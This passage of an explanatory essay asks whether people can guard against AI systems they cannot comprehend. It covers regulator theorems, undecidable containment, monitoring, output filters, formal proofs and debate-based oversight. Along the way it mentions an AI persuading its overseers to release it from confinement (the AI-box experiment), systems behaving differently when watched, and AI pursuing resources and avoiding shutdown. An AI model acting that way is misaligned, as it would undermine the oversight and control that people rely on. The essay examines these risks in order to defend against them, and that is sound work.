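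The entropy version assumes that the disturbances have definite probabilities and that, once we know the response, we are at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance, or H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R). The second assumption corresponds to having no repeats in a column. The proof combines it with the fact that learning the response cannot, on average, make us less certain of the outcome, or H(E) ≥ H(E | R). Together these give H(E) ≥ H(D | R), and H(D | R) equals the right-hand side of the formula.

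The entropy version can mislead guardians because entropy is an average. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance adds only about 0.00002 bits, so a regulator can score very well and still permit the disaster. An intelligent opponent can also choose whichever disturbance the guardians handle worst, which makes averages even less useful. The counting version does not depend on how likely each disturbance is.

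Neither version distinguishes harmless outcomes from harmful ones. If the gardener's tomatoes grow equally well at 15, 16 and 17 degrees, it doesn't matter that three outcomes remain. The assumption about columns also fails for some of the best safeguards, such as a dead man's handle, where one response gives the same outcome for many disturbances. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss good options. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook, describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both descriptions could be right, because the proof is easy but checking whether a real safeguard meets the assumptions takes work.

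Guardians can also put a barrier in front of the regulator. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety, measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, and K is the variety that a buffer removes. Suppose thick walls reduce the weather's effect, so that the greenhouse is at 13, 16 or 19 degrees before the gardener does anything. With the same heater and fan, she can now keep it at 16 every night.

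A barrier can be far more drastic when the threat is an AI system. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let a confined system answer only yes or no. Its guardians could prepare for both answers, whereas there are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter messages. But they would lose most of what the system could have told them, and one wrong answer could still do great harm if the question was whether to launch a missile.

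A regulator must also be able to tell which response to use. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits how well a regulator can choose its response. A gardener with a broken thermometer has as many responses as before but can only guess between them. With a working one, she could follow a card listing the right response for each temperature without knowing why nights get cold. Ashby also discussed systems so large that people must regulate them without ever knowing them completely, according to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of his textbook. So the law requires enough responses and the information to choose between them, which is much less than comprehension.

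### Must a guardian have a model of the threat?

Ashby later helped prove a theorem that seems to require more. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The wind, the light and the angle of the bird's flight are disturbances, the bird and the gun make up the system, and the regulator is whatever happens in the hunter's brain. If the regulator has to be a model of the system, a guardian apparently needs a model of the threat. This sounds close to P2, the premise that protection requires comprehension.

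Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system is a model of that system. Here, a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, and it is a model if it always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

Suppose that an optimal regulator responds to some state in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. It could then shift slightly towards the response whose outcome was already more common overall, making that outcome more common still. This would reduce the entropy, which is impossible because the entropy was already as low as it could be. So an optimal regulator gets only one outcome from each state. If several responses produce that outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them, so it has one response for each state.

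For the greenhouse with thick walls, the rule is to use the heater at 13 degrees, do nothing at 16 and use the fan at 19. A card with this rule on it counts as a model of the greenhouse, although nobody could learn any physics from it. Conant and Ashby also admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. One example would be a gardener who tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters.

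Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the designer of a regulator must make a model, and that a successful and efficient brain must learn by modelling its environment. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) still uses the strong reading of the theorem, that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that the claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates is false if "model" has its usual meaning. Under the 1970 definition, a device that only copied the system's state as its output would count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, which people guarding against an opaque technology cannot do. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a greenhouse that reached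 50 degrees every night would have perfectly predictable temperatures but would kill its tomatoes.

Wentworth then proves a stronger theorem under stricter conditions. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's file in the morning, keeps only brief notes, and learns in the afternoon which decision she has to make. If the possible decisions are varied enough, and she wants the shortest notes that will always let her decide as well as possible, her notes must contain exactly the probabilities that the file supports for the patient's condition, so they really are a model of the patient. The theorem therefore applies only when decisions are optimal, information arrives in stages, stored information must be kept to a minimum, and the possible decisions vary widely.

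People who guard against a general-purpose AI system are in a somewhat similar position, because they don't know in advance which of its abilities will matter. This is the best support for P2 in the work on regulators. But the doctor in the example has to make the best possible decision every time, while a guardian may only need to avoid disaster. Lifeboats are a poor response to most of what happens on a ship, but they may be enough to keep the passengers alive. Wentworth's theorem does not show how much of a model an adequate guardian needs.

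*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a different repair, which covers regulators that are merely adequate. In its model, a regulator and its environment affect each other step by step, and an observer chooses which of their combined states are good. The regulator is good if, from at least one starting point, the pair stays in good states forever.

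The observer picks a set of good states that the pair never leaves once it enters. For each state of the regulator, the observer lists the environment states that can occur alongside it in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can treat these lists as the regulator's beliefs. The lists change with new information as the beliefs of a careful but possibly forgetful reasoner would. According to these beliefs, the regulator's goal is always met.

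Even a doorstop passes this test. It has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the doorstop's model trivial, unlike that of a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. They stress that an observer attributes the beliefs to the regulator, and reject the idea that designers must begin by building a model. Their proof covers only systems without randomness.

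A doorstop protects a child's fingers without comprehending anything, so the repaired theorem does not support P2 either. But somebody decided that the door should stay open and saw that a wedge would hold it. People could still decide which outcomes they would accept from a technology that nobody comprehends. Showing that the system could never produce any other outcome would be much harder, because that depends on everything the system might do.

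### The impossible harm-checker

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm can correctly determine in a finite time, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the algorithm to its own code and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. The algorithm's answer about that program would then be wrong.

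Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing's result to argue that nobody can guarantee protection from a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. Their proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that an algorithm called Harm can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T with an input I. Write a second program that first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people.
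3. If T finishes, the second program goes on to harm people. If T runs for ever, the second program never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Harm's answer about the second program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They define containment as blocking its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allowing them otherwise. A guardian would need to solve the harming problem for arbitrary programs to do this, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

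The proof that Harm cannot exist is sound, but the paper's title suggests more than the proof supports. Sealing a machine in a room forever would not count as containment under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, because the seal would block harmless actions along with harmful ones. Most people would say the room contained the machine. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation separately and object that people would lose the machine's benefits. That may be a good reason to reject isolation, but it doesn't prove that isolation would fail.

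The proof also applies to ordinary computers. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and no algorithm can identify every harmful program that someone might write. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are still confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but concede that computability theory cannot settle the question. Their doubt may be justified, but it has to be based on what a superintelligence could do, because undecidability applies to both cases.

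The argument also has little to do with human comprehension. A guardian far more intelligent than the system would face the same limit if an algorithm could carry out the guardian's reasoning. So undecidability does not support P2, the claim that safeguards fail because of a lack of comprehension.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 draft by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, claimed that containment was impossible in principle. The version published in 2021 claims this only about total containment, and adds that approximate methods might at best reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small amount above zero. But a low error rate across all programs might not protect people from an opponent, who can look for a program that the checker gets wrong, even if there is only one in a million.

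Newspapers and institutions gave the result a broader meaning. The Max Planck Society, the institution behind part of the work, titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Manuel Alfonseca told the technology reporter Yuan (2021) that people could not fully control machines of human-level intelligence either, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Although nobody can, locks and courts still protect people from one another.

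### Rice's theorem and unmonitorability

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One example is whether a program that checks passwords accepts exactly one.

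Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any property that some programs have and others lack. An algorithm can easily count the lines in a program, or run it to see whether it finishes within a million steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem more carefully, to properties of the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Guardians can therefore still search a program's text for a forbidden command, but a program may achieve the same effect by other means.

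In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for a related limit on monitoring, which is that people cannot reliably foresee some abilities of an advanced AI system. He argues this because such systems are very complex, human understanding is limited, and new abilities can emerge unexpectedly. Unlike Rice's theorem, his conclusion does not follow from agreed definitions, so it is only as strong as the evidence about actual systems.

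If Yampolskiy is right, his claim gives some support to P3, the premise that protection takes monitoring and monitoring takes comprehension. But a guardian who did not foresee an ability may still notice when a system uses it. A bank that never imagined a certain kind of fraud can still see that money is missing. Whether this is enough depends, as with Wiener's bottle factory, on how much harm the system does before anyone reacts. Yampolskiy himself is cautious about confinement, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 advice that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box.

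### What guardians can do instead

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge answered the containment paper within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a guardian usually cares about only one. Anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints a sentence and stops. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras's theorem.

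The busy beaver game supports this reply but also shows how much work a particular case can take. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper, the best known machine with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had worked out whether roughly 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled the remaining cases and proved that the known machine was the five-state busy beaver, using software to check the proof.

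People can sometimes settle hard cases one at a time, even though no general method exists. But this took decades even for machines whose descriptions fit on a few lines of paper. One machine with six states is known to run for more than 10^36,534 steps. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the complexity of a method for deciding such cases must grow without limit as the machines get larger. A guardian who studies one AI system at a time therefore can't be sure of finding a proof about the next one.

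CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since engineers could in principle build it so that it did not. The result about the harm-checker would then no longer apply to containment. But this would limit what the system could do. Many AI agents are useful because they write and run new programs, and their developers would have to restrict this. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

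Guardians can also refuse whatever they cannot verify. Turing's result rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but it allows one that approves a program only after proving it safe. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the containment paper, told the Max Planck Society that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". A checker might never finish its analysis, but a guardian can set a time limit and refuse any program that has not been approved by then.

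A checker that never approves a harmful program must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it refused only a thousand, or any other finite number, somebody could add those programs to it as a list of exceptions and have a perfect harm-checker, which is impossible. The refused programs might all be ones that nobody would want to run. But if they include the most profitable systems, guardians will be under pressure to approve them without proof that they are harmless.

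Melo and colleagues propose designing AI systems from the start so that their safety can be proved. Engineers would begin with a small set of components they had proved safe, and join them only in ways they had proved to preserve safety. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all safe in the sense the engineers had defined. But the restrictions may rule out the most useful systems. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that formal verification, the practice of proving that a program behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They thought it could not cover machines meant to help with epidemics or climate change. This is a judgement about which machines would be useful, and no theorem establishes it.

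Checking a finished model on every input is rarely possible. A model that accepts just 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has around 2 × 10^90 possible inputs, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues describe filtering the output instead, which takes less computation. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with one it has already approved.

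Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to suggest drug doses. A judge could compare each suggestion with a table of maximum doses and replace any that exceeds the maximum with advice to call a pharmacist. If the judge works and nobody can bypass it, no excessive dose will leave the system, whatever happens inside the model. The people who build the judge need to know about doses but don't need to comprehend the model. This is a counterexample to a strong version of P4, because a machine can guard against a system that no human comprehends if people can check the machine's simple task.

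The guarantee covers only what the judge tests. Five permitted doses within an hour might kill a patient, and a filter that checked each dose separately would miss this. Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A table of doses is easy to write, but nobody has a table that separates harmless from harmful advice about running a country. The filter also takes computing time, and its replacement outputs may be less useful than the model's original ones.

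The method also requires the model to finish, because a judge cannot examine an output that never arrives. A typical neural network always finishes because it does a fixed amount of computation for each output, but an agent that calls the network repeatedly may not. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. This makes questions about its behaviour decidable, but does not make the agent safe or the answers quick to compute. The limit also prevents the agent from doing work that needs more steps.

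Real computers have limited memory, so Turing's proof does not apply to them. A closed computer with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle it is possible to find out which. But a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to examine. Melo and colleagues add that the checking computer would have to be much bigger than the one it checked, and that checking the bigger computer would require an even bigger one. In practice, the amount of work is therefore a more serious obstacle than undecidability.

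### Knowing who will win

The filter worked because the judge's builders knew which outputs to reject. Guardians may not know which outputs to reject from a system whose plans they cannot follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. For example, a spectator who could always predict a chess engine's next move could play as well as the engine by making those moves herself.

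Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out, however, in essays such as *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that someone who cannot predict a strong chess player's moves can still predict that the player will win. A spectator who understands none of the moves can calculate the expected score from the players' ratings, which are based on past results. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 percent of the available points, with a draw counting as half.

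This counts against the idea that guardians must comprehend a system before they can predict anything important about it. But the prediction depends on knowing that the engine is trying to checkmate its opponent. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all his pieces. A spectator who knew an engine was very strong, but not which game it was playing, could not predict whether it would try to keep its queen or give it away. Similarly, guardians who don't know a system's goal can predict that it will probably achieve that goal, but not whether people will survive.

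People might infer a system's goal from what it has done before. After a few games, a spectator would notice which version of chess an engine was playing. The inference is much weaker if the system can tell when people are watching. For example, Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

Guardians may be able to predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its goal. Several writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have argued that money, computing power and not being switched off would be useful for almost any goal. If so, guardians should protect bank accounts, computers and the off switch in particular. This is only a tendency, since a system that aimed to finish one task quickly might have no use for more money.

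A correct prediction is useful only if people can act on it in time. A spectator who expects the engine to win can refuse to bet her house against it, but the prediction is no help if she has already made the bet and the game has started. Guardians who expect a system to defeat them in any open contest have good reason to limit what it can reach before they switch it on.

Such a limit can hold whatever the goal is, like the random noise in the drug survey. A barrier around an AI system could work similarly, but its builders would have to know every way through it, including through the people who operate it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers, and he persuaded some of them to let him out. There were only a few conversations and he did not publish them, so they are weak evidence about what a machine could do. But the volunteers he persuaded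 let him out even though they knew exactly what he was trying to achieve.

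## Can people check a result they cannot follow?

Guardians who can't predict what a system will do may still be able to check what it produces, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed only at the 24th prime, 89. Anyone told that the answer is 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number known as RSA-250. The computation would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years, but a laptop can check the answer in a fraction of a second.

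The multiplication is equally convincing whether the factors came from a professor, a known liar or a machine that nobody understands. This puts the checker in a better position than Goldman's novice, who had to judge how trustworthy the experts were because she could not evaluate their claims.

In October 2026 the American company OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a certain kind of puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that experts can now examine the AI's output. If the disproof holds, the gap between finding and checking solutions is narrower than people thought, because finding them is easier and checking them is as easy as before.

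To call a technology safe, guardians usually have to show that something never happens, which tests alone can rarely do. They usually need a proof that covers every case, and a proof can be too long for anyone to read.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. (Countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.) Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890.

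Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a new proof in 1976 that no map needs more than four colours. If some maps needed five, we could take one with as few countries as possible. If it had a country with only three neighbours, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours didn't use. So the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain such a country. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent over 1,000 hours showing that none of them could appear in it, so no such map exists.

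Nobody could repeat the computer's work on the four-colour theorem by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof is something a mathematician can survey, which means going through all of it and being convinced. He thought people believed the theorem partly on the evidence of an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a colleague named Simon so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko argued that an appeal to a computer plays the same part in an argument, so any difference has to come from our evidence that computers are reliable.

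Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, a computer gives them another way to find out. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and that anyone who calculates on paper has to trust that she made no mistakes.

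The history supports these replies. People could survey all of Kempe's proof, and they still missed its mistake for eleven years. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand, which Appel and Haken were able to repair. But the story about Simon is a fair warning, because Appel and Haken's program had been written for this one problem, so there was little other evidence that it was reliable.

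Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, and Benjamin Werner dealt with this in 2005. They started from a simpler proof that other mathematicians had published in the 1990s and wrote out the whole argument, including the computer's part, for Coq, a general-purpose program that checked every step. Readers could now rely on a program that many other people had used for unrelated proofs.

### What a proof assistant checks

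Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a formally written proof. Examples include Coq and the newer Lean, which is now popular with mathematicians and AI companies. Suppose an author wants to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal statement is that if a = 2m and b = 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, then some whole number k satisfies a + b = 2k. The author offers k = m + n. The program checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) follows from rules it already has, and that this proves exactly the formal statement. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof.

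A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. The rest of the program can contain mistakes, and an AI system can guess at the steps, because a correct kernel will reject an invalid step. People therefore don't have to trust the author or follow the proof, but they do have to trust the kernel, the axioms (the assumptions the proof starts from) and the formal statement. They can test a kernel by checking the same proof with one that somebody else wrote. They can also have Lean list the axioms, which reveals whether the author used the keyword "sorry" to skip a step. The statement is different for every theorem, so somebody has to read each one and decide whether it matches what people meant.

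Until recently, writing proofs that a computer can check was so much work that few mathematicians bothered. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) calls it "excruciatingly tedious". AI systems now do much of the writing and can produce proofs on a scale that no human author would attempt. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted every step.

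If that report is right, people have good reason to believe a result even though nobody has followed the argument for it. Like the filter for drug doses, this counts against P4, the premise about machine guardians. The mathematicians needed to understand the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a few lines to state, but not the proof or the model that helped find the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

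On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that fourteen more manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at the frontier.

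About 42 percent of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, came with a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same share at the end of November. A label saying that the main result has a formal proof is weaker evidence than a proof that someone has run. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 groups of results, 19 of which carry this label, and warns that the labels do not show that the code passes Lean's checks.

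One of the best-supported results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript claims that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that an outside group has replicated the Lean check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so a mismatch with the original problem is unlikely. But Leech and colleagues also write that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection as a whole match the original problems.

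People have to check the other 216 or so results by reading them. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Even specialists find the manuscripts hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a colleague who could not understand the one on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the collection, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

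AI systems can help people check proofs, although their results are less certain than a kernel's. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool that looks for mistakes in ordinary written proofs. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. It is unclear whether these preprints overlap with the October collection. Their main conclusions still held after revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OSVerify also found an error in a different paper after twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models had found none.

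These accounts come from people presenting the tool's successes, so they don't show how often it misses something. The twelve clean checks are more instructive. Goldman's formula for combining opinions implies that a second reviewer adds little if it tends to miss what the first one missed, and models trained in similar ways may well miss the same things. A kernel avoids this problem because it rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible the step looks.

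### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Even the four-colour theorem is narrower than people might expect, because it covers only maps in which every country is a single connected piece of land. The United States doesn't meet this condition, since Canada separates Alaska from the rest of the country. If all the pieces of each country must have the same colour, some maps need more than four colours.

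A mismatch can be much worse when people rely on the statement for protection. Suppose engineers want to prove that a hospital pump never gives more than the maximum dose, and they write the requirement as

limit − dose ≥ 0

Suppose the engineers require that the limit minus the dose be at least 0. For ordinary numbers, this means that the dose is at most the limit. But if they record doses in whole milligrams using Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, Lean defines the result of subtracting a larger number from a smaller one as 0. If the limit is 50 milligrams and the pump gives 800, then 50 − 800 = 0, which meets the requirement. Since every possible dose meets it, the engineers can prove their theorem in one line, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof even though the pump can still kill the patient.

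Writing "dose ≤ limit" would fix this. The engineers could have found the mistake without studying the proof, by asking whether the requirement rules out a dose they know is fatal. This test is useful for any formal requirement, but it detects only mistakes that affect the cases people think to try.

Such mistakes are common even among specialists. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. AI models later audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. Another seven translations were faithful, but the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, has had 511 corrections of this kind to its 3,604 statements. The figures also show that people and machines can find many of the mistakes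 once they look.

The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, shows how experts can disagree about a statement even when its proof isn't in question. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the 1,147-page written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand". A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official problem description excludes that kind unless someone also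 proves further properties of the theory. Lean's kernel can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what people wanted to know.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. They asked a chatbot to translate this proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

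The same team then examined OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. One bound in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and so proves less. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

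This kind of mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas, but less to a guardian, who mainly needs the final theorem to be true and to mean what people think it means.

### What would "does no harm" say?

If people could prove that an AI system does no harm, they could rely on it without following how it works, much as they rely on the four-colour theorem. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs two mathematical descriptions, a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings and a safety specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

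Suppose an AI system controls the floodgates of a reservoir above a town. The world model would cover rainfall, the flow of the river and the movement of the gates. The specification might say that the annual chance of water entering the town must stay below one in 10,000. Engineers know enough about rivers that they could write both without knowing how the AI system works internally.

"Does no harm" is much harder to write down, even for floodgates. Opening them in a storm might save the town but drown a farmer's sheep. If harm means any loss, the system harms the farmer, and perhaps no setting of the gates is harmless. If harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, the world model also has to predict what would have happened otherwise, since the sheep might have drowned anyway if the dam had burst. The specification also has to set a time period, because releasing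 water to protect the town this year may wear away its riverbank over the next thirty. It must also set an acceptable level of risk, because requiring zero risk would rule out every action, including leaving the gates alone.

Somebody has to choose these things, and a proof can't show that they chose well. A narrow specification, such as the one about water in the town, avoids most of these questions but doesn't protect the farmer. It may still be worth having, because people can agree that a town should not flood without agreeing on everything that counts as harm.

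Andrew Dickson made a different criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the human body or a society precisely enough, or collect enough data about its present state, for a proof to strongly guarantee what will happen to it. This is convincing for a chatbot that might persuade someone to stop taking her medicine, because no equation predicts how she will respond to a message. It is less convincing for the reservoir, because engineers already use imperfect models of rivers and allow a margin for error. Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to represent uncertainty.

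Margins help only with quantities in the model. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A later proof showed that seL4 can keep one program's data secret from another, but it explicitly excluded leaks through timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that lets one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. The theorem about seL4 was still true, but secrets could leak through timing, which it did not cover.

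The people who worked on seL4 knew about timing and said they had left it out. With a technology nobody comprehends, a proof might be just as valid and still miss a route nobody has thought of. Guardians can reduce this danger by restricting what the system can affect. If the reservoir's system can only move the gates, the world model has to describe a river and some machinery, but if it can also send messages to the staff, the model has to describe how they will react to anything it might write.

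## Can a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system?

People can rely on a formal proof only if they can write down what they want proved. Nobody has a formula that separates good plans for a city's hospitals from bad ones. If an AI system proposes a plan, somebody has to judge it, and the judge may know much less than the system. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods by which a weaker supervisor judges or trains a more capable AI system. If such methods work, they count against P4, which requires some human to comprehend whatever a machine guards against.

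### Letting two systems argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for a weaker supervisor to judge a stronger system in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

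Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, without comparing the beaches, prices and weather. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that her first answer was not the best.

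A debate follows a single line through a huge number of possible arguments. Each side attacks the step it thinks is weakest, so if a strong opponent can't find a bad step, the judge has some evidence that the steps they didn't debate are sound too. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say people would have to test in each setting.

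Counting prime numbers shows how much work a debate can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge has no time to count them. Alice must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, her total implies a wrong count for the upper half, and her opponent, Bob, disputes that half. If she gives a false figure, he can dispute the lower half. They keep halving the disputed range until, after about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

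Irving and colleagues also stated a general theorem about such games, in which the judge works in polynomial time. This means the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, she can answer the questions in a class called P. If someone gives her an answer to check, as with the factors of RSA-250, she can settle those in a class called NP. A debate of polynomial length, with both sides playing perfectly, lets a suitable judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

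The proof uses the fact that anyone can restate a PSPACE question as a game with a quick referee. The answer to question *q* is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here H is the judge's quick check of the finished debate. The formula means that Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. If both players are perfect, a judge who can check only the rules and the final score can learn who should win a game that would take her longer than the age of the universe to analyse.

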